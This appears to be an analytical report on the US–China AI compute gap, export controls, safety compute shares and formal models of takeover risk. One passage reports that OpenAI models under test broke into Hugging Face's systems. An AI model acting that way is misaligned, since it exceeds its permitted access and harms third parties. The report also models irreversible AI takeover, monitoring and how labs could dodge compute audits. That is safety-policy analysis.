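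Memory is the main obstacle. Huawei built many of its 2025 chips from foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied that year, it would reach only about 11 percent.

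These comparisons use theoretical arithmetic speed, which can overstate or understate the gap. Nvidia's B300 costs about twice as much as Huawei's newest chip and does 6.75 times as much arithmetic per second, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. For tasks that depend on moving data, which include much of the work of answering users, Huawei's chip may be equally good value. But Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier, so the gap in training is probably wider than the difference in theoretical speed.

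Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It calculates the site's power from the cooling equipment on the buildings, and judges which buildings are operating from signs such as parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice OpenAI's figure at the end of 2025, so part of China's advantage in electricity goes to powering less efficient chips.

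Epoch AI found in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but it also finds that the record capacity for a single AI data centre has been doubling every seven months. Horinger's size limits how large a training run China can easily carry out in one place. It is weak evidence of China's total compute, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites.

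| Comparison | Ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | National shares of all AI compute, an older estimate |
| Wang | 7 to 1 | National capacity in November 2026 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Projected national access under tighter controls |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | One large site in each country |
| Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 | One year's production by one company in each country |

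The last figure is so much higher than the first three mainly because Chinese companies use many American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips are about as efficient as OpenAI's, they amount to more than a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. How far behind China is in compute therefore depends heavily on American law and how well officials enforce it.

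Users in China have noticed the shortage too. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) says that in November 2026 DeepSeek began to cut off long conversations with people who don't pay, and that users reported daily caps and a limit on how much text they could enter. Anthropic's customers had also run into limits that spring. This rationing shows that demand exceeds supply in both countries, but it does not show which country is shorter of chips.

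### Export controls from 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them since October 2022. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS began in November 2023 to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

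In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. An industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached these subsidiaries during the period of uncertainty. BIS stated in May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed, but it did not make data centres stop using the chips they already had.

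Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the controls on direct sales. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. It now considers applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case, provided the exporter meets strict conditions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and guard against remote use by unauthorized users.

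TIME cites a report that the policy change might give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that many would match the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a sale of three million, which would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Both figures describe what the policy might allow, and actual sales could be much lower.

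The United States next targeted the renting of computing power. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. He has since returned.

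BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
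- Data centres that already provide such compute must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

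BIS sets the threshold for "significant" low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, less than 1 percent of Horinger's total. BIS also adds up the chips in data centres that operators have linked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a large order among several sites.

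As of December 2026, an American company may sell China an H200 or a similar chip only with a licence from BIS. According to the law firm Fenwick, an eligible chip must score below 21,000 on the same measure, about 1.3 times the score of an H100. Nvidia's B300 scores about 54,000, and the United States still bans sales of chips that powerful to China. Until recently, Chinese companies could rent many of the chips they were not allowed to buy, and the new rule formally closes most of that gap. How much it reduces China's compute will depend on licensing and enforcement, and it is too early to see the effects of either in the data.

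### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, despite having nine times the compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones. In May Anthropic put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at "at least several months", and in November Wang put it at six to nine months.

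These estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models but increasingly keep their best ones private, so the four-month figure may overstate how far behind China is. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so their lead could be longer than comparisons of public models show.

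A large advantage in compute can produce only a short lead, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, both increase their compute *g*-fold each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of *e* each year. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of *g* × *e* each year, so it reaches the leader's present level in ln *R* / ln(*g* × *e*) years. The table uses *g* = 4, OpenAI's recent rate. Its last column assumes, purely for illustration, that the compute needed falls to a third each year (*e* = 3).

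| Compute ratio | Lead if methods never improve | Lead if compute needed falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 9 to 1 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 11 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 25 to 1 | 28 months | 16 months |

The lead grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese compute, so even a large increase in the ratio adds a few months. Efficiency gains shorten the lead because a follower can reach last year's frontier with far less compute than the leader spent on it. These gains help the follower only if it learns the better methods, but most of those methods do leak, as Arbel and Tokson argue. The calculation also treats each country as a single developer. If American compute is split among more serious competitors than Chinese compute is, the ratio between the two countries' best laboratories will be smaller than the national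 ratio.

Wang's figure of six to nine months is at or below the bottom of the last column. Distillation may explain some of the difference. The answers a company collects from a rival's model reflect the rival's expensive experiments, so the company gets some of the benefit without repeating them. But slightly faster improvement in methods would explain the difference just as well, so we can't tell from the calculation how much distillation contributes.

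Distilling a rival's model requires access to it, so a lab generally can't start until the model is available, and it can't overtake the rival by imitation alone. But distillation keeps a follower close behind, which is enough to threaten a leader that plans to spend a few months on safety. The leader can make distillation harder by detecting suspicious accounts or by releasing its best models to fewer people.

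Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Washington and the American laboratories moving against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, all in November 2026. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from three to six months to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both are forecasts, and before the new rule came out, Wang had already estimated a lead of up to nine months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would require more. In the table's last column, the lead would reach 16 months only if China had to rely almost entirely on Huawei's chips, and China would still have the American chips it already owns until they wore out.

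## Records of how laboratories divide their compute

Chip counts show how much compute a developer has, but not how much of it goes to safety. Outsiders depend on companies to publish that information, and companies publish very little. The best single figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute during one week in July.

### Anthropic's week in July

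Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The estimate excludes compute that serves customers, so safety research's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower.

Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, according to a Chinese account of the disclosure, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company excluded research that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its misuse classifiers. It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small share of effort.

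That last point is reasonable, but it isn't strong enough to rely on alone. Safety researchers may run small experiments because those answer their questions or because they can't get chips for larger ones, and either would produce a low safety share.

Anthropic published the figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A laboratory's total compute is easier to verify than how that compute is divided. Chips and power lines are hard to hide, but a chip looks the same from outside whether it is used to test a model for deception or to make the next one better at mathematics. The 6 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, and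 the company describes its measurements as prototypes. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

Press accounts disagree about a second figure in the disclosure, 12 percent. IT之家 reports it as the safety share of AI-driven research, which would mean that this research devotes a larger share to safety than Anthropic's research as a whole does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The disagreement doesn't affect the 6 percent figure, but it matters for policy because one option Anthropic discussed is limiting the compute available to AI research agents.

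A single week's figure can mislead in either direction because research compute use varies sharply from week to week. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for capability research, and then starts a training run that needs another 60. The safety share falls from 6 percent to less than 4, although safety research still uses 6 units. A burst of testing before a release could raise the share just as quickly. The July figure is therefore decent evidence that safety work, narrowly defined, gets a small part of Anthropic's research compute, but it can't show whether that part is growing, and it doesn't cover other companies.

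### From research compute to all compute

To turn 6 percent of research compute into a share of all compute, we need to know what share goes to serving customers. Gan calculates from one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, which appear to be Anthropic's, that at most 27 percent of its spending on compute went to serving paying customers, well below the 45 percent he assumes in his starting case.

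This is firmer evidence than the July estimate in one respect, because companies that sell shares in the United States are legally liable for misleading statements in registration documents such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. But accounts record money rather than chip-hours, and "not paying customers" includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models as well as research.

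If all of the 73 percent were research compute, safety work would get about 4.4 percent of the total. Some of the 73 percent goes to free users and internal use, which lowers the safety share somewhat, so 4 percent is a fair guess if the July week was typical. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Four percent of that is about $400 million, almost as much as the company spent on all its compute in 2023.

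A small share of a fast-growing stock can be a lot of compute. Gan makes the same point with a scenario in which a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety amounts to twice as many chips half a year later. Whether safety researchers need a constant share or a constant amount depends on whether their problems grow with the models. If stronger models take more compute to test and are harder to control, last year's amount will not be enough.

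### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's best-known promise on safety compute was for a fixed amount, although most people remember it as an ongoing share. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over that period.

OpenAI's 2023 promise covered only a fifth of its compute "to date", so the amount was fixed just before the company's compute began to grow very quickly. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023 and kept it running, the team would have had 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the company's 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The team's share of computing capacity would have been even lower, because newer chips do more work per watt.

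"Secured" could also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. But even if OpenAI had already secured by July 2023 all the compute it was running at the end of 2024 (0.6 gigawatts), a fifth of that would be only about 6 percent of its power at the end of 2025. So if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, its safety share would probably still have ended up in the single digits.

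Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything near 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of those people said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last year.

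Anonymous sources may have grievances, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. The pledge's wording is also ambiguous. It names neither a unit nor a timetable, which makes it almost impossible to break in any given month, because the company can always say that the compute will come later.

A different 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring increases the compute used by that work by about 20 percent. A job that needed 100 chip-hours now needs about 120, a sixth of which goes to monitoring. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute.

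OpenAI uses compute for safety when it monitors its current models for bad behaviour, and this may take far more compute than its safety research, depending on how much work the monitoring system covers. But monitoring is part of day-to-day operations and does not necessarily teach anyone how to build a safer model. If OpenAI one day publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety, readers will need to know whether the figure includes monitoring, research or both.

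### The call for a third

In the 2024 Science article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable with spending on capability, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

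A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the comparison is rough. A budget includes salaries, and safety research probably relies more on salaries and less on chips than capability research does. A company could employ a third of its researchers on safety and still give them only a tenth of its research compute. Bengio and colleagues also include ethical use, which is broader than preventing harm from models that escape control. They base their proposal on a judgement about how serious the problem is, not on a calculation of what each extra unit of safety research would achieve, which is a question for formal models.

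| Figure | Share | Share of what | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety research, 13 to 20 July 2026 | About 6% | AI research compute | Company's own estimate for one week |
| Paying customers, 2026, from Gan | At most 27% | One laboratory's spending on all compute | Calculation from company accounts |
| OpenAI, 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, for use over four years | Promise, reportedly not kept |
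| OpenAI monitoring, August 2026, from Constantin | About 20% extra | Compute cost of the monitored work | Company's own figure |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | AI research budgets, in money | Recommendation |

No two rows have the same denominator. Only the first measures how much compute a laboratory actually gave to safety research.

### Work that serves both ends

Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out mixed work, which could matter a great deal because some of the most important safety research has also been very good for business. Training on human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, developed the method in 2017 to teach a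 system a goal that nobody could write as a formula.

Five years later, training with human feedback made language models much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model they trained, the feedback stage took less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the present race.

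It is hard to say how an accountant should have classified that work. In 2017 it looked like safety research, but by the end of 2022 it was among the industry's most valuable capability techniques. The researchers' intentions would not have settled the classification, since they could want a safer model and also produce a better product.

Capability work is also sometimes mislabeled as safety work. A team that makes an AI agent more reliable over long tasks can describe this as alignment, since the agent does what its user wants more often. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests correlate closely with a model's general capability and the compute used to train it, so a company can report progress on those tests simply by training a bigger model.

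Because of this overlap, the claim that safety work makes the leader lose its lead applies mainly to safety work without commercial value. Anthropic's 6 percent is a rough estimate of that work's share of research compute. If the company stopped all of it, capability research would go from 94 to 100 percent of its research compute, an increase of about 6 percent. Assuming that Anthropic's compute grows as fast as its spending, fourfold a year, the company gains that much compute in a little over two weeks.

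On this evidence, safety research has used too little compute to explain much of any company's position in the race. Other kinds of caution, such as delaying a release for tests or pausing a training run, could still help a rival because they take time however much compute goes to safety. A company that raised safety's share of its compute to a third would also be taking much more compute from its other work.

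Because of the overlap, a company may also develop AI faster than before if it spends more on safety and picks the projects with the best commercial side effects.

### Verified disclosure

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed replacing one-off figures with regular ones. Their work for the AI Futures Project describes "verified compute allocation disclosures", which a company would produce in four steps.

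1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours it used and details that depend on the type of job. For research, the log names the owner, the code and the data, and links to any AI agent that started the job. For customers' requests, it notes whether the company also trains on them. For monitoring, it shows which jobs are under watch.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit, estimates how many were idle, and sorts the jobs into capability and non-capability work, partly with AI and partly by hand.
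3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that it and the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability research in step 2. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define but say its exact position matters little, so long as a company can't get large capability gains from work outside capability research. That is the right priority for a scheme meant to verify a slowdown. But if companies also had to limit their capability research, the next technique like human feedback would compete with ordinary training for chips, and safety researchers might avoid useful projects because of how an auditor would classify them.

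To discourage false labels, each disclosure would describe a random sample of non-capability projects, for example 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project is about 96 percent. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent for one disclosure and about 97 percent over six. These figures assume that each sample is fresh and that a reader can recognize capability research from its description, which a laboratory that was cheating carefully would try to prevent.

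The percentages that accompany the proposal are a hypothetical example. In the version without pacing, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, customers 19, safeguard classifiers 4, other research 4 and idle chips 7, with another 2 percent for customer traffic that the company also trains on. The example is still realistic, because non-capability research is about 6 percent of research compute, the same as Anthropic's estimate, and the customer share is within Gan's limit of 27 percent.

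In the version with pacing, capability research falls to 19 percent of all compute and customers get 51 percent. Other research rises to 11 percent of all compute, or 37 percent of research compute. That would meet the share Bengio and colleagues call for if all of it were safety work and budgets were divided the same way as compute. But most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

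Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat under the basic version of the scheme, for instance by using compute outside the logged system or by misclassifying capability research. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, the records would be accurate enough to confirm a cut in capability research from 64 percent to 19, but not to distinguish a safety share of 4 percent from one of 8.

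Detecting safety research is harder than detecting compute. As Gan notes in a survey of earlier work, chip monitoring can help enforce rules on large training runs, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither method reveals what a researcher hopes to learn from an experiment. To find that out, an auditor needs the code, the data and people who understand both, all of which companies guard closely.

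Laboratories might report more accurately if they were penalized for mistakes. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial reports or place them under a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that executives who could be liable for a false figure would do much of the checking themselves.

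## Models of dividing compute between safety and capability

To judge whether a company divides its compute well, we need to know how much danger an extra chip-hour of safety research removes, and what the company or its customers give up for it. Gan puts both into a mathematical model of a single developer. In the model, a regulator decides how the developer divides its compute and tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, without taking too much from customers or delaying any advance by more than a year.

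Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the probabilities below show what certain assumptions imply and are not forecasts. The model is still useful because it compares the two sources of extra chips for safety research: capability research and customers.

### How much fewer chips slow research

The model covers the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at practically every intellectual task. The period has not begun. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives its forecasters' median dates for the start, which fall between 2027 and 2030.

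Write *x* for the share of compute that goes to capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers, so that:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Its total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. Capability rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at this speed:

speed = φ × (*x* × *K*)^ε

The factor φ measures how much the developer's current models help with research, and it is ten times larger at the end than at the start. Gan sets the exponent ε, the research elasticity, at 0.5. This makes speed proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed.

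At full speed, with compute shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, the developer finishes in month 18. If it halves the share for capability research from 50 to 25 percent, research runs at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its old speed, given the same models and total compute. If total compute never grew, the work would take √2 times as long and finish in month 25.5.

But compute grows, so the slower developer does more of its work when chips are plentiful. Doubling compute every six months doubles research speed every twelve. The research capacity that the full-speed developer has accumulated by month *t* is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 in month 18. The slower developer reaches the same capacity when this expression is √2 times as large, 2.59, in month 22.1. Giving up half its research chips therefore delays it by about four months.

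The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, keeping full speed at 18 months.

| Research elasticity | Speed with half the research chips | Month of completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 22.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 23.4 |

The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as the product of compute for experiments and cognitive labour, and examines how far one can replace the other. A cut in compute reduces only the experiments when people do the cognitive labour, but it reduces both when AI does, because AI also runs on chips. This is a reason to expect an elasticity above 0.5 during a takeoff, unless extra research effort brings sharply diminishing returns.

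### Safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. With a different share, the developer learns at this multiple of the usual rate:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 0.05)

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff learn by watching models that customers already use. The second half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or 1.21, so the developer learns about a fifth faster. Putting all its chips into safety research would make it learn only 2.7 times as fast as it does at 5 percent.

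The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it can come about in two ways. *State hazard* comes from models that are already running. It builds up month by month, because a model that runs for longer has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways that nobody expected. It depends on how far capability advances and not on how long the advance takes. Together they give the danger at any moment:

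danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Adding this up over the whole takeoff period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

The difference between the two hazards explains why slowing down isn't automatically safer. A slower developer takes the same steps, so its step hazard is unchanged, but it spends more months at each level and accumulates more state hazard. Its total risk falls only if it learns enough in the extra months. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) proves that if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a constant lower share makes catastrophe more likely. In his example of this case, a rule that stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk.

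When safety research works, a modest increase in its share of compute reduces risk considerably. If the developer doubles its safety share to 10 percent by diverting chips from serving customers, it accumulates enough extra knowledge over 18 months to make its final model 27 percent less dangerous. On the equations above, *H* falls from 1.39 to about 1.05, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 65 percent. Customers lose about 6 percent of the value of their service during the takeoff period, but capability isn't delayed. If the chips came from capability research instead, the takeoff period would last about 18 days longer.

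### Where 75 and 40 percent come from

Those results depend on two probabilities that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters say they are highly uncertain and offer the numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, takeoff at full speed lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A safety regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

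All of these are judgements, and other people's are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff period, so they should be lower, but probably not by that much, so he also reports results for 25 percent.

Gan uses the 75 percent figure to set the size of the danger and the 40 percent figure to set how well safety research works. To account for the difference, Gan treats the whole safety regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute stands still. This is the model's weakest assumption. The regime the AI Futures Project envisions would also push companies to choose safer but more expensive designs and to withdraw models they caught misbehaving. Gan attributes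 the entire fall in risk to a year of ordinary safety research, which probably makes that research look more productive than the forecasters meant.

He does test other values for the risk after a pause. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best policy in the table below would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, that policy would leave it at 43.

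### Letting customers pay

Suppose the regulator leaves capability research at 50 percent of compute and takes all the extra safety compute from customers. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The table shows how far Gan's policies reduce the risk within that limit. The last column assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed.

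| Policy | Safety share | Risk, from 75% | Risk, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| One change, after about a year | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, then falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

None of these policies delays capability, so the developer keeps whatever lead it had, to the extent that research speed determines that lead.

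Timing accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers give up the least early on, when the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which the full-speed developer covers in the last three months. By then, the twelve-stage policy has returned safety research to its usual 5 percent.

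A 51 percent risk is still appalling. If the service budget were three times as large, taking compute only from serving customers could lower the risk to 36 percent, and also cutting capability research could lower it to 34 percent.

The model leaves out the main reason a company would resist. A developer finances its next chips with revenue from customers and evidence of demand, and customers who get less may move to a competitor. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under any policy, which is defensible over 18 months because companies order most of their compute well in advance. Over a longer period, a developer that kept turning customers away would end up with less compute for everything, including capability research. Gan also models only one developer and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay. His companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier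 AI* (2026) adds competing laboratories to the same framework.

### When capability research should pay instead

A chip taken from capability research removes about 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers, because slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers then get better models later and wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can let customers use them.

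The size of that second loss depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use. Gan calculates a break-even point of 63.5 percent of the developer's compute. If customers could use more than that once the takeoff period ends, delay would hurt them more than giving up compute for safety research, so the regulator should take the compute from them. If they could use less, the regulator should take some from capability research. For example, customers should give up the compute if they can use everything that safety research doesn't need, which is 95 percent, but capability research should contribute if they can use no more than their original 45 percent.

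The break-even point moves a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others.

| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 63.5% |
| Research elasticity of 0.3 | 98.2% |
| Research elasticity of 1 | 41.1% |
| Capability research gets 65% of compute at full speed | 97.4% |
| Capability research gets 35% | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
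| Value of extra service to customers falls off faster | 239.9% |
| Value of extra service to customers falls off more slowly | 42.9% |
| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 60.9% |
| Risk at full speed of 25% | 63.5% |

At any figure above 95 percent, the developer gives up less by taking compute for safety from capability research than from customers, no matter how much compute customers could use. A low elasticity favors taking it from research because the developer then loses little time when it gives up research chips. A large research share does too, because one percentage point is then a smaller part of research compute. The probability of catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree about where the compute to reduce it should come from.

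There is some evidence on two of these assumptions, and in both cases it points towards capability research. The company accounts discussed earlier show that at least 73 percent of one laboratory's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That is above the 64 percent at which Gan's answer flips, but not all of it was capability research, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's was only about half in 2025. The way buyers of AI services respond to prices over short periods also implies that the value of extra service falls very fast, which would put the break-even point far beyond 100 percent.

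The starting case, in which customers pay for everything, therefore deserves less weight than its prominence in the paper suggests.

Where the compute for safety research comes from often matters less than whether more safety research is done at all. In the starting case, adding capability research cuts to the twelve-stage policy lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, even if customers can't use any of the freed chips. With a 65 percent research share, the same change lowers the risk by 8.5 points, which is large enough to matter.

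### Early or late, and whether to stop

The AI Futures Project disagrees with the advice to act early. It wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and stronger models can help with safety research. Its forecasters consider fixed compute shares flawed because they add most of the extra time while models are still weak.

Gan compares different start times for a 12-month pause within the takeoff period. During the pause, the chips from capability research go to safety research. Under his usual assumptions, pausing at the very start is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of what researchers learn at the start is also useless by the end, the best time to pause is month 9, which reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared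 with 30 percent for an immediate pause. So waiting is better only if later research is much more productive and early research goes out of date. Even then, the gain is only three percentage points, and a developer that plans to wait might never pause.

A developer that pauses capability research gives up less than it might seem, because its compute keeps growing during the pause. After a year it has four times as many chips, so an eighth of them can do the capability research that used to take half. It can then follow its original path a year late and still have most of its compute for other things.

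Among policies of this kind that keep the monthly danger below Gan's ceiling (about 1.6 percent per company, with three companies), the one with the smallest losses has the developer put all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months. The developer then gives 21 percent to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, compared with the 51 percent achievable by taking compute from customers without any delay. However, customers get no service for 7.5 months and lose about eleven times as much value as under the earlier policies, and every advance arrives 7.5 months late.

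Whether a leader can do that without losing its lead depends on how long the lead is. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have no new American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy.

### If safety research works less well

Gan's 75 percent already assumes a good deal of successful safety research. At the usual 5 percent share, the knowledge that the developer builds up over 18 months makes its final model almost five times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. If safety research works less well than that and the models are just as dangerous underneath, full speed is even riskier, and extra safety compute may not help much. These are Gan's results for a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, with customers supplying the extra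 chips:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with the larger safety share |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times the starting case | 51% | 31% |
| Starting case | 75% | 58% |
| Half | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter | 98% | 97% |

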